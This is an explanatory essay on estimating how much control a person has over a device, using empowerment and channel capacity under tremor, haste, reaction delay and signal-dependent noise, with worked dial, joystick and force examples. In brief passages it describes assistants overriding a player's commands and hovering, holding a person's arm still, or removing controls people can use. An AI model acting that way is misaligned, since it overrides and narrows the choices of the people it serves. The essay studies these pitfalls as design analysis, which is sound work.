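# Motor noise, precision and reaction time in estimates of how much control a person has

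## Counting the options of a person who acts imprecisely

Researchers in robotics, human–computer interaction and AI safety estimate how much control a person has over their surroundings. An assistive robot, driver-assistance system or software agent can use this estimate to decide when to step in. The estimate requires a model of the person as well as the world, because two people may be able to do different things with the same machine.

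A home assistant laying out a touchscreen panel for someone whose hand shakes might show either sixteen small buttons, each for a different combination of light and heat, or four large ones. An assistant that counts buttons will choose the sixteen. Whether that gives the person more control depends on how often they hit the button they aim at, and tremor affects this a good deal. Dunlop and MacKenzie (2026), in *Modelling and Correcting the Effects of Tremor on Touchscreen Interaction*, asked 24 volunteers without a tremor condition to tap targets roughly 5 to 12 mm wide while electrical stimulation shook the hand that held the phone. Misses rose from 3.9% without stimulation to 19.2% at the strongest setting, even though the volunteers slowed down from 471 to 574 milliseconds per tap.

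### Bits, channels and empowerment

Comparing the two panels requires a unit of control. The usual one is the bit, which comes from information theory, the field Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines. One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Settling a choice among sixteen equally likely possibilities takes four bits, since each bit halves the number that remain.

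Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result. Conditional entropy, H(S | A), is the uncertainty that remains about S once A is known. Mutual information, I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S on average.

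A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that can be achieved by any way of choosing the inputs.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this to a creature or robot acting in the world. The input is a sequence of actions, the output is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel between them:

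empowerment = max over p(a) of I(actions; later perceived state)

The maximum runs over every probability distribution p(a) that the agent could use to pick its actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, whether or not it ever behaves in the way that reaches the maximum. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv) gives a simple illustration: an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, while an agent that can reliably produce two distinguishable states has two options. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when nothing is random, the measure reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent with sixteen buttons that never fail, each with a different result, therefore has 4 bits of empowerment, and an agent with four such buttons has 2 bits.

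### Helping without guessing the goal

Helping someone by guessing their goal works badly when the guess is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person in the middle of a grid, with heavy blocks on all four sides and a helper that could move the blocks. When the helper inferred the person's goal from two candidates, the person always reached it if the true goal was one of the two. Otherwise, the person reached it only 55% of the time, partly because the helper sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. A helper that raised the person's empowerment did not need any candidate goals, and the person always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other helper guessed correctly.

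Other researchers have reached the same position from different starting points. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares the helper to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that human goals change and outsiders cannot reliably identify them, so an assistant does better to protect a person's ability to reach many possible goals.

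Leaving goals out can make the number of bits misleading, though, even for a person with perfect control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case with four possible goals and three turns. In one arrangement, the person may flip any of seven switches, but the robot blocks every move towards a goal. In the other, the switches are frozen and the goal moves work. The first arrangement scores 9 bits, from eight choices on each of three turns, and the second scores about 3.7, even though the person can reach none of their goals in the first. Imprecision is a separate way for the number to mislead.

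### Two buttons that may go wrong

Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, use a pop-up window with OK and Cancel buttons to show how unreliability enters the calculation. They count in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose first that each of the two buttons always produces its own outcome and that the user is equally likely to press either. The uncertainty about the outcome is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of this uncertainty, so the user has 0.69 nats of control.

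If the Cancel button produces the OK outcome one time in ten and both buttons are pressed equally often, the uncertainty about the outcome stays at about 0.69 nats. But 0.16 nats now remain even when the button is known, so control falls to 0.53 nats, or 0.76 bits. The maximum in the definition occurs when the reliable button is pressed about 54% of the time, but using that mix doesn't change the second decimal. If both buttons went wrong one time in ten, control would fall to 0.37 nats.

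In the last case each button leads to either outcome with equal probability. The user's choice of button then gives no information about the outcome, so control is zero, even though the user can still press either of the two buttons on the screen.

### What stops an option from being usable

The pop-up example represents all of a person's imprecision with one set of probabilities. A real person's imprecision has at least four sources, and an assistant that models only one of them will still overcount that person's options.

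Execution noise is random error in the movement itself, as when a finger lands beside the button. The tapping results under induced tremor measure it.

Too little time is a different problem, because most people can be accurate if they go slowly. *Log2Motion* (2026) simulates a finger using a phone. The simulated finger missed a 4 mm button about 8.5% of the time with a careful movement and 42.5% with a fast one. For a 10 mm button, it missed 1.5% and 2% of the time. These figures come from a model, not from people, but they suggest that hurrying reduces accuracy only slightly on large controls and greatly on small ones, so a small button that is a real option for someone with time can be a poor one for someone in a rush.

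Reaction delay is the time between an event and the start of the person's response to it. An undo button that disappears before the user has noticed the mistake is no use to them, however steady their hand. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith also ran an experiment in which twelve people steered a car along a moving road on a phone, using the commands left, right and stay. With no disturbance, the calculated control was 1.10 nats. Random noise in the car's position lowered it to 0.34, and adding a delay of ten steps, about a third of a second, lowered it to 0.04. Participants kept the car on the road significantly better in the undisturbed condition than in either of the others. The delay was in the system rather than the person, but a person's own reaction time is part of the same loop of seeing and steering. With only twelve people and three conditions, the experiment is weak evidence that the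 measure predicts performance, and it did not test delay alone.

Finally, a person may be unable to perceive the difference between two outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues built this limit into their definition of empowerment. A neurosurgeon might see that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, the patient doesn't know of this control and the measure doesn't count it. In their grid-world simulation, an agent that can push a box and see it has up to 7.79 bits of empowerment over five steps. If the agent's sensors don't detect the box, it has 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as in a world with no box.

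The body can also rule out an option for reasons unrelated to randomness. Du and colleagues draw a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to pass through, and another leads to the same place as its neighbour. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two.

### The intended command and the executed action

An estimate of how much control a person has can change completely depending on what counts as their "action". The action could be the intended command, which is what the person tries to do, or the executed action, which is what their body or the device they use produces. Motor noise is the random variation between the two.

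Suppose an assistant calculates empowerment from a log of taps. Software responds the same way every time to a tap at the same coordinates, so each action in the log has one certain outcome. The estimate for the sixteen-button panel is therefore the full 4 bits, however badly the person's hand shakes, because all of the noise arose before the assistant recorded the tap. If the assistant applies the same formula to the same screen but treats the intended command as the action, every miss adds to H(S | A) and the estimate falls.

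An assistant usually observes only the actions a person executes, not the ones they intended. Dunlop and MacKenzie knew each volunteer's intended target because the screen had specified it. After the sessions, they used this information to train a program that corrected the recorded touches with data from the phone's motion sensors, which significantly improved accuracy. An interface can therefore correct some of the noise and give a person more control without steadying their hand. At home, the assistant isn't told the intended target, so it has to infer the intention or assume something about how the person's inputs scatter around it.

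In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) give their assistant a model that assumes the person falls short of the best achievable result. The reasons they list include imperfect execution of actions and limited information. Trendafilov, Murray-Smith and Polani (2015) note in *Empowerment as a metric for Optimization in HCI* that making any such model more accurate makes the resulting measure more reliable but takes more resources.

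### How reliable is reliable enough

In what follows, a usable option is an outcome that the person can bring about on purpose, with a stated reliability, in the time available. "On purpose" ties the definition to the intended command. The required reliability has to be chosen, because no measurement supplies it. In the tapping experiment, volunteers hit the target on about 96% of attempts without stimulation, 93% with light stimulation, 88% with medium and 81% with strong. With a threshold of 95%, hitting the target counts as a usable option only without stimulation. With the same data and a threshold of 90%, it also counts under light stimulation, and at 80% it counts in all four conditions.

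*Understanding SC 2.5.8*, accessibility guidance from the web standards body W3C, describes a minimum size of 24 by 24 CSS pixels for controls (a CSS pixel is a unit of screen size independent of display resolution). Smaller controls need enough space around them. The guidance lists hand tremor among the reasons for the rule. A stricter W3C criterion sets the minimum at 44 by 44. These are sensible rules for a web page that strangers will use, but they are not enough to predict whether a particular person will hit a particular button.

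Heitzig and Potham avoid a sharp cut-off by raising each probability of success to a power greater than one before adding them up, which gives less weight to unreliable outcomes. With a power of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as two options, and a choice between two coin tosses, which has four possible outcomes at 50% each, counts as one. The designer still has to pick the power. Heitzig and Potham derive from their axioms that it must exceed one and argue for 2 as the natural value, but a designer who cares more about reliability can set it higher.

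The threshold matters because channel capacity does not include one. If the sixteen small buttons on the home panel form a ring and one press in five lands on a neighbouring button, on either side equally often, capacity falls from 4 bits to about 3.1. Four large buttons that never fail provide only 2 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment still chooses the small ones, even with a correct model of the tremor. Counting only the options that are at least 90% reliable reverses the order, with none on the small panel and four on the large. The results differ because capacity, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, describes what a channel can carry over many repeated uses, where the sender can make up for errors. Capacity may be the better measure for lights and heating, since the person can look at the room and press again, but it is a poor measure for a button that sends money or releases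 a dose of medicine.

The probabilities have to come from observing people, and no one kind of study provides them all. Laboratory tasks can isolate noise, speed or reaction delay because the experimenter sets the target, but the volunteers are often young and healthy (the average age in the tremor experiment was 25) and the sessions are short. Dunlop and MacKenzie cite a four-week field study of people with motor impairments, in which the same person's abilities differed significantly from one session to the next. Driving studies, shared-control experiments and brain-computer interface trials add real machines and time pressure. Observations of people using assistive devices at home capture variation from day to day, and experiments on felt control test whether people feel that they caused the result.

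## How assumed noise changes the computed amount of control

An assistant's noise model is its assumption about how a person's inputs scatter around what they intend. An assistant that leaves out noise assumes the person never misses. Changing the noise model can change the computed control by several bits for the same person and device, and can reverse which of two devices the assistant picks.

### Counting sequences without noise

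A person who can take any of A distinct actions at each of n steps can choose among Aⁿ sequences (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*). If nothing is random and every sequence ends in its own distinguishable state, empowerment is log₂(Aⁿ), or n log₂ A bits. With five actions and five steps, there are 3,125 sequences and empowerment is 11.6 bits.

That figure is an upper limit, and the actual value is much lower in many worlds because different sequences of actions lead to the same place. The grid-world agent in the previous section had five actions and five steps, but going left and then up ends on the same square as going up and then left. It could reach only 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits.

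In some worlds, an agent's empowerment reaches its upper limit, the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that senses every action it has taken, so each sequence produces a different sensor state wherever the agent is. A text document behaves much like this because it keeps every keystroke. Ten keystrokes on a 30-key keyboard come to 49 bits, and a calculation that assumes no noise gives that value both for a fast typist and for someone who hits the wrong key half the time.

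Jung and colleagues simulate a taxi with noisy movement on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has six actions, and each attempt to move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Three steps allow 216 action sequences, or 7.75 bits. The computed empowerment is lower, from about 2.2 bits in the worst states to 4.0 in the best, partly because different sequences can end in the same state and partly because some moves are random.

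Noise also affects which action sequences a calculation keeps. Tracking every sequence takes too much computation when a program looks many steps ahead, so one method that Salge and colleagues describe keeps only the few that contribute most to empowerment. Without noise, two sequences that end on neighbouring squares contribute as much as two that end far apart. With a little noise, the neighbouring endings overlap, so the method keeps sequences that end further apart.

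### Continuous movement

Without noise, a continuous action such as moving a slider has infinite capacity. Salge and colleagues explain that a real number with unlimited precision can hold unlimited information, so a person who could place a slider exactly and see exactly where it was could send any message with a single movement. If a person can distinguish positions on a 16 cm slider to the nearest millimetre, there are 160 positions, or 7.3 bits. Every tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 bits.

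A computer simulation can't represent infinite precision, but the problem remains in another form. If every action the program tries leads to its own end state, then in every state empowerment is the logarithm of the number of actions tried, so it doesn't distinguish good positions from bad ones. Jung and colleagues therefore add a small amount of Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise by hand, which they say can be interpreted as limited precision in the agent's actions or sensors. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) follows them in its simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to calculate empowerment, although the simulated cart itself moves without any randomness.

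Adding noise to keep the capacity finite is still standard practice. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) do this by adding "a small amount of noise" to the final state, and they interpret the result as the number of options open to the agent.

The exact amount of assumed noise often matters little when a robot compares its own positions. If the noise is small in every direction, halving it adds about the same number of bits at every position and doesn't change their ranking. But nobody chose the noise level as an estimate of how precisely people move. An assistant that uses it to measure a person's control assumes that the person moves as precisely as the simulated robot.

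### The Gaussian channel

With Gaussian noise, the capacity of a continuous movement in one direction has a simple formula:

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

Here P is the power, the average squared size of the intended movement, and N is the variance of the noise, the square of its standard deviation. The formula follows from the definition of mutual information. The uncertainty of a Gaussian variable grows with the logarithm of its standard deviation. The result of a movement has variance P + N when an observer doesn't know the intention, and N when they do. Capacity is the difference between the two uncertainties, which is half the logarithm of (P + N)/N.

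A person's computed control is 1 bit if the signal power P is 3 times the noise variance N, 2 bits if P is 15 times N, and 4 bits if P is 255 times N. If P stays the same, going from 2 bits to 4 requires the standard deviation of the hand's noise to fall to about a quarter of its value.

Suppose the true ratio is 15, so the person has 2 bits, but the assistant assumes a noise standard deviation one hundredth of the real one. It then uses a ratio of 150,000 and computes 8.6 bits, enough for nearly 400 positions when the person can manage about four. Each time the assistant halves the standard deviation it assumes, the estimate rises by up to one bit in each direction of movement.

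The formula limits the average power of a movement, not its maximum size. Salge and colleagues say they chose this limit because it makes the problem solvable, and that a fixed range would suit a real motor better. A fixed range would also better suit a hand on a slider. With a fixed range and Gaussian noise, the best way to use the channel is to aim at a finite number of separate levels. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (Dytso, Yagli and colleagues, 2019) gives the first firm bounds on that number. So in theory, even a smooth slider is best used as something like a row of buttons, with the number of buttons depending on how noisy the hand is.

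### Several directions of movement

A joystick moves in two directions, and a hand may be steadier in one of them. Suppose the noise variance is 1 sideways and 4 forwards, and the person has a fixed total power to divide between the two. The capacity of the joystick is the largest sum of the two single-direction capacities that any division achieves. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, give the solution. In terms of noise variance, each direction i receives

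Pᵢ = max(w − Nᵢ, 0)

where w is the one value that makes the shares add up to the total. This procedure is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The height of the floor in each direction is its noise variance, the amount of water is the total power, and w is the level of the surface. The lowest part of the floor fills first.

With a total power of 3, the water only just reaches the forward floor, so all the power goes to sideways movement, which gives 1 bit. With a total power of 9, the water level is 7, so sideways movement gets 6 and forward movement gets 3. The capacities are 1.40 and 0.40 bits, and the total, rounded after adding, is 1.81 bits.

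This matters to someone with little strength. At a power of 3, an assistant that locked the joystick so that it moved only sideways would compute no loss of control. But the lock would stop the person from pushing forwards, which they could otherwise do, though imprecisely, and might need to do to reach a door straight ahead.

The assumed noise can also reverse a comparison between devices. For example, a person might be able to rest their arm on a slider, giving noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a joystick has noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two directions. With a total power of 3 for either device, the slider gives 1.85 bits and the joystick 1.32. If the assistant assumes noise ten times smaller on both, it computes 5.11 bits for the slider and 7.24 for the joystick, and wrongly picks the joystick. The order reverses because the number of directions matters most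 at low noise, whereas the precision of the best direction matters most at high noise.

Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor. With a weak motor, empowerment is low when the pendulum hangs down and high when it is upright, so a controller that seeks empowerment swings the pendulum up. With a stronger motor, a ridge of high empowerment appears around the hanging position, and the controller can leave the pendulum there. They changed the power and not the noise, but the formula depends only on their ratio, so dividing the assumed noise variance by ten has the same effect as multiplying the power by ten.

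### Noise in the hand, the screen and the assistant

The computed amount of control depends on where the noise enters as well as on its size. Suppose a person has P = 15 and N = 1, and the designer adjusts the joystick so that the same push moves the cursor four times as far. If all of the noise arises at the end, for example because the person sees the cursor's position imperfectly, the larger movements are easier to distinguish from the noise and capacity rises from 2 bits to 3.96. If all of it arises in the hand, the joystick amplifies the tremor as much as the intended movement, and capacity stays at 2 bits at any sensitivity.

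Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, make the same distinction for simulated pendulums. The system amplifies process noise along with the control signal, while observation noise determines how finely the agent can resolve the end state. Chung and colleagues' method adds noise only to the final state. An assistant that used it unchanged for a person with a tremor would compute more control every time it raised the sensitivity, although the person would gain none.

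The assistant can also add noise. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate each agent's empowerment by treating the other agents' actions as added noise in that agent's channel. If a person has P = 15 and N = 1, and the assistant's movements add a noise variance of 2, the person's control falls from 2 bits to 1.29.

An assistant can still help more than it interferes. Shah and colleagues simulated two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, neither pendulum reached the upright position if its torque limit was below about 0.5. When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum reached upright in many cases where it couldn't alone. The simulated agents had an exact model of the physics, which an assistant working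 with a person lacks.

### A dial with sixteen sectors

The numbers in this illustrative example are calculated, not measured from people. A designer can divide a ring-shaped touch dial with a circumference of 16 cm into 16 sectors of 1 cm or 4 sectors of 4 cm. The person aims at the middle of a sector, and their presses land around that point with an endpoint spread of 1 cm. Without noise, the two dials give 4 and 2 bits, like the button panels in the previous section.

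With noise, a press on the fine dial lands in the intended sector 38.3% of the time, in each neighbouring sector 24.2% of the time, in each sector two away 6.1% of the time, and further off about 1% of the time. Once the intention is known, the uncertainty about where the press lands, H(S | A), is 2.10 bits. The dial is the same all the way round, so the best strategy is to aim at all the sectors equally often, which gives 4 bits of uncertainty before the intention is known. Capacity is therefore 4 − 2.10, or about 1.90 bits.

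On the coarse dial, 95.4% of presses land in the intended sector and 2.3% land in each neighbouring sector. The remaining uncertainty about where a press will land is 0.31 bits, and capacity is about 1.69 bits.

As with the ring of buttons, the fine dial still scores higher than the coarse one, and it would do so however unsteady the hand, because each coarse sector is four fine sectors merged, and merging outcomes can't add information. The extra 0.21 bits come from seeing more precisely where a press landed, which tells an observer a little more about where the person was aiming. Measures based on the probability of reaching each goal, such as goal-attainment power, treat a press in the wrong sector differently.

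With motor noise, dividing the dial more finely soon stops increasing capacity. If the dial had 64 sectors, the noiseless count would rise to 6 bits, but with a spread of 1 cm, capacity cannot exceed 1.95 bits however many sectors there are.

The effect of noise adds up over a sequence. Five presses on the fine dial allow 16⁵ sequences, just over a million, which an assistant that assumes no noise counts as 20 bits. Accounting for noise reduces this to about 9.5 bits, equivalent to choosing reliably among roughly 700 outcomes. Even that overstates the control of someone entering a particular five-part setting, because their chance of getting the whole sequence right is 0.383⁵, or 0.8%, compared with 79% on the coarse dial. If wrong presses do no harm, the person can correct each one as they go, which takes an average of 2.6 presses per fine sector.

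A person's misses can look like control. Someone who always aims at the same fine sector will still land in about seven different sectors, producing 2.10 bits of variety without making any choice. Tiomkin and colleagues stress that empowerment measures only the variety that comes from intentional control. An assistant that just counted the different outcomes it had seen would overestimate how much control the person has.

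Suppose now that the designer can use the space saved by the coarse dial for a two-way switch that never fails, which adds 1 bit. An assistant that ignores noise compares 4 bits for the fine dial with 3 for the coarse dial and switch, and picks the fine dial. One that assumes the correct spread of 1 cm compares 1.90 with 2.69 and picks the coarse dial and switch. Here is the same comparison for a range of assumed spreads:

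| Assumed spread | Presses that hit the intended fine sector | Fine dial | Coarse dial and switch | Assistant picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.00 bits | 3.00 bits | Fine dial |
| 0.25 cm | 95% | 3.69 bits | 3.00 bits | Fine dial |
| 0.5 cm | 68% | 2.76 bits | 3.00 bits | Coarse dial and switch |
| 1 cm | 38% | 1.90 bits | 2.69 bits | Coarse dial and switch |
| 2 cm | 20% | 0.94 bits | 1.76 bits | Coarse dial and switch |

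The choice changes at a spread of about 4 mm. To choose well here, an assistant only needs to know whether the person's spread is above or below that.

### When the assistant assumes too much noise

Suppose a second person's spread is only 0.25 cm, but the assistant assumes 1 cm because that was the average in some group of users. It installs the coarse dial and switch, which give this person 3.00 bits instead of the 3.69 they would have had with the fine dial. With the fine dial, they could have chosen any of 16 settings with 95% reliability. Now they have eight, from four sectors and two switch positions. They lose the in-between settings, such as a room slightly warmer than "warm", and any sequence of those settings.

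The opposite mistake, giving the fine dial to the person with a 1 cm spread, loses 0.79 bits, compared with 0.69 for the first mistake, so the two look about equally bad. They differ more when measured by the number of options each person can use with 95% reliability. The first mistake halves the steady person's options, while the opposite mistake reduces the unsteady person's from eight to none.

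But underestimating noise is easier to notice than overestimating it. The unsteady person misses more than half the time, and they or the assistant will soon see it. The steady person almost never misses on the coarse dial, but someone with a 1 cm spread would also hit the coarse sectors 95.4% of the time. If the assistant records only which sector each press lands in, the two people look much alike at first. It would take about 65 presses in a row without a miss to reject the larger spread at the usual 5% level. An assistant that never offers the fine dial may therefore take a long time to learn that the steady person could use it.

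A larger overestimate of noise can lead the assistant to remove a control altogether. If it assumed a spread of 4 cm, it would compute only 0.10 bits of control for the coarse dial. Given room for either that dial or a single two-way switch, it would install the switch. A person whose real spread is 1 cm would then have 1 bit of control instead of 1.69, and two settings instead of the four they could hit 95% of the time. A designer who overestimates noise to be safe can therefore cause an assistant that maximises computed control to take away controls people can use.

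### Noise that grows with the movement

So far the noise has been the same size wherever the person aims. Human motor noise is often signal-dependent, meaning its standard deviation grows with the size of the motor command. Two noise models that agree at one force can give very different counts at other forces.

Another example is a control that responds to how hard the person presses, from 1 to 20 newtons (N), where 1 N is roughly the weight of a small apple. The designer wants force levels that the person won't confuse, so the range extending two standard deviations on either side of each level must not overlap the next level's range.

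If the spread is always 5% of the force, each level must be about 1.22 times the one below it. That allows 15 levels from 1 N to 16.6 N. If the spread is a constant 1 N, the levels must be 4 N apart, which allows only five, at 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 N.

The two models agree exactly at 20 N, where 5% of the force is 1 N, and differ most for light presses. The first model has nine of its 15 levels below 5 N, while the second has only one, at 1 N. An assistant that measured someone's tremor during a hard press and assumed it was constant would ignore nearly all the light touches, which the person controls best.

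Calibrating with a light press and assuming constant noise overestimates the person's control. At 1 N the spread is 0.05 N. If the spread were 0.05 N at every force, levels could be 0.2 N apart, giving 96 levels, more than six times as many as the person can use. Most of the extra levels would be heavy presses that the person couldn't tell apart.

With proportional noise, the number of levels depends on the smallest force included. If the range went down to 0.01 N, the 5% rule would allow 38 levels, and every further tenfold extension downwards would add 11 or 12 more. *On the Capacity of a Class of Signal-Dependent Noise Channels* (Ghourchian, Aminian and colleagues, 2017) proves that capacity is infinite when the noise is purely proportional to the signal and the signal can get arbitrarily close to zero. A realistic model therefore needs a noise floor, which is noise that remains however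 small the command. The size of that floor and the rate at which noise grows with force have to be measured in the laboratory.

Ghourchian and colleagues also show that more noise can increase capacity when the noise depends on the signal. They compare noise with a constant standard deviation of 1 to noise with a standard deviation of 1/x, for inputs x between 0 and 1. The second standard deviation is larger at every input below 1, but the capacity is infinite, because the amount of scatter can reveal which input the sender chose. Similarly, a capacity calculation could count the choice between pressing carefully and pressing wildly as a form of control if the results looked different enough, though few people would want to keep the option of pressing wildly.

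Existing software can represent noise that varies with the action. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) uses neural networks to compute both the expected result of an action and its spread, so the spread can differ between a gentle command and a forceful one. Karl and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated pendulum. An assistant would still need data from the person to fit the networks.

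### A simulated arm

Trendafilov and Polani (2019) applied signal-dependent noise to a model of an arm in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law*. (Fitts' law relates the time a pointing movement takes to its distance and the width of the target.) They wanted to know whether empowerment could explain why people reach in such similar ways, moving smoothly with a speed that rises and falls in a bell shape.

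Trendafilov and Polani modelled the state of the arm as its velocity and acceleration, and the command as the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. One source of noise grew with the velocity and another with the square of the jerk. They computed empowerment for each combination of velocity and acceleration on a grid. It was highest when the arm was at rest and fell as the arm moved faster or accelerated harder, because the noise then hid more of the effect of each command.

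They then simulated a reach of 16 cm in 200 milliseconds with four bell-shaped velocity profiles that ended in the same place at the same time. Average empowerment over the movement ranged from 0.82 bits for a profile based on a sine wave to 0.94 bits for the best. The second-best averaged only slightly less, at 0.93 bits. The best profile used a larger command at the start, which kept the velocity below 1.3 metres per second. Profiles that started more slowly had to catch up later and reached up to 1.6 metres per second.

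Computed control can differ by about 15% between two reaches to the same point in the same time, depending on how the person moves. A noise model fitted only to where movements end would not capture this difference. An assistant that changes the path of a movement, for example by smoothing the person's input, may also change how much control the person has during the movement.

The simulation is weak evidence about real arms, though. Trendafilov and Polani assumed the noise levels and the arm's dynamics rather than fitting them to measurements. Different values could change how far apart the profiles are, and perhaps their order. The model also omits the delay between sensing and acting, which matters a good deal in a movement lasting 200 milliseconds. Trendafilov and Polani did not compare the model with human data, and they leave user studies for future work.

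The 0.94 bits is empowerment computed one step ahead, so it measures how well the arm's next state reflects the next command and does not directly measure how many targets the person could hit. One-step empowerment is greatest when the arm is still. An assistant that maximised it moment by moment would have a reason to slow the person down or hold their arm in place, even when they wanted to reach something 16 cm away.

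## Which measures of control take imprecision into account

Measures of control treat two kinds of error differently, even when the outcome is the same. A person who wants the light on but turns on the heating may have hit the wrong button by accident, or may have misread the labels and pressed the button they meant to. The accidental press is noise in the channel between the intended command and the result, while the misreading is noise in the person's policy, the rule by which they choose what to attempt.

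Suppose a person has two buttons and gets the wrong outcome one time in ten. If this happens because their finger slips, their empowerment is 0.53 bits. If it happens because they choose the wrong button, their empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for someone who never makes a mistake. Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on how the person actually chooses.

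One reason to leave imprecision out of a measure of control is that mistakes may be temporary. Someone who misreads the labels on a panel this week may know them next week, and an assistant that lowered its estimate of their control because of those mistakes might remove the panel before they had learned it. But an assistant deciding whether to step in today needs to account for the mistakes the person will make today.

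### Correcting along the way

The usual definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the person commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance and looks only at the end state:

open-loop capacity = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Nobody steers a wheelchair like that. In the closed-loop version, each action can depend on everything the person has seen so far. Mutual information no longer works as a measure of control in this case, because an action chosen in response to a state also carries information about that state, and the formula would count the world's influence on the person as the person's influence on the world. The replacement is directed information, from a 1990 paper by James Massey:

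closed-loop capacity = max over p(aₜ | past actions and states) of Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Each term measures only how much the actions improve a prediction of the next state when the earlier states are already known. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this extension of empowerment to Capdepuy and prefers it as a starting point because it is more general. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to take much more computing time, although they cite an example of Capdepuy's in which feedback increases empowerment.

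The touch dial from the previous section is another example. Suppose the dial keeps the last sector pressed, the person's presses have a spread of 1 cm, and there is time for two presses. If the person has to choose both presses in advance, the second overwrites the first, and they have 1.90 bits of control over the final setting of the 16-sector dial. If they can look after the first press and press again only if it missed, their chance of ending on the intended sector rises from 38% to 62%, and they have at least 2.3 bits.

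Feedback helps here because the person can leave a good result alone. But if both presses counted, as when entering a two-part code, the person would have 3.8 bits with or without feedback. *Closed-loop Parameter Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) restates the standard result that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, including a Gaussian one, though it simplifies the coding and makes errors rarer.

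Closed-loop capacity is a maximum over strategies, so, like the open-loop version, it does not account for bad choices. It also assumes the person can react between one step and the next. With steps of a twentieth of a second, it would include corrections that no one is fast enough to make.

### The spread of end states

Computing a capacity takes too long when a robot has to learn while a person is using it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with something much simpler. From each state, their program tries a handful of random action sequences and records where each one ends. The variance of those end states stands in for empowerment, and the assistant's reward is

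R = R_task + c × variance of end states

where R_task covers the general parts of the job and c sets how much the variance matters.

Measuring control by the variance of end states has a weakness, because noise also increases that variance. With Gaussian noise, the variance is P + N, where P is the power of the intended movement and N is the noise variance, while capacity depends on P/N. Suppose P = 15 and N = 1 in one state, and P = 12 and N = 8 in another. The variance is 16 in the first and 20 in the second, so an assistant that maximises variance steers towards the second, where the person has 0.66 bits of control instead of 2.

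Du and colleagues say that their proxy assumes noise that is the same in every state and small compared with the signal, which rules this example out. If N is the same in every state, it adds the same amount to every score and cannot change the ranking. They also acknowledge this flaw, listing sensitivity to noise that varies between states as a limitation.

Those conditions are hard to meet when a person is involved. In the previous section, making the joystick four times as sensitive left a person with a tremor at 2 bits, but it would raise the variance of their end states from 16 to 256.

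In the grid world with heavy blocks, where reachable states could be counted more directly, the proxy did somewhat worse than the count. With the proxy, the simulated person reached the goal every time from the centre of the grid but took 6.7 steps instead of 4.8. From a corner, they succeeded in 99% of trials instead of 100%.

The main test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A "copilot" program could override the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Du and colleagues first tested copilots with simulated pilots, each impaired in a different way. One pilot, which took a wrong action 30% of the time, landed 11.6% of the time alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with a copilot rewarded for the variance of end states. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the two copilots had about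 the same landing rates, 38.4% and 37.3%.

Twenty people (average age 25) then played 50 rounds with each kind of copilot, in balanced order. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that received the variance bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

That is good evidence that the bonus helps people land, but weaker evidence that it gives them more control. On a seven-point scale, players agreed more that they had sufficient control with the bonus copilot (4.7 against 3.6), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the bonus made the lander steadier and slower but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters. When Du and colleagues set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Players seem to have traded some fine control for a lander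 that was more tolerant of mistakes, which may also be why the error-prone simulated pilot improved so much.

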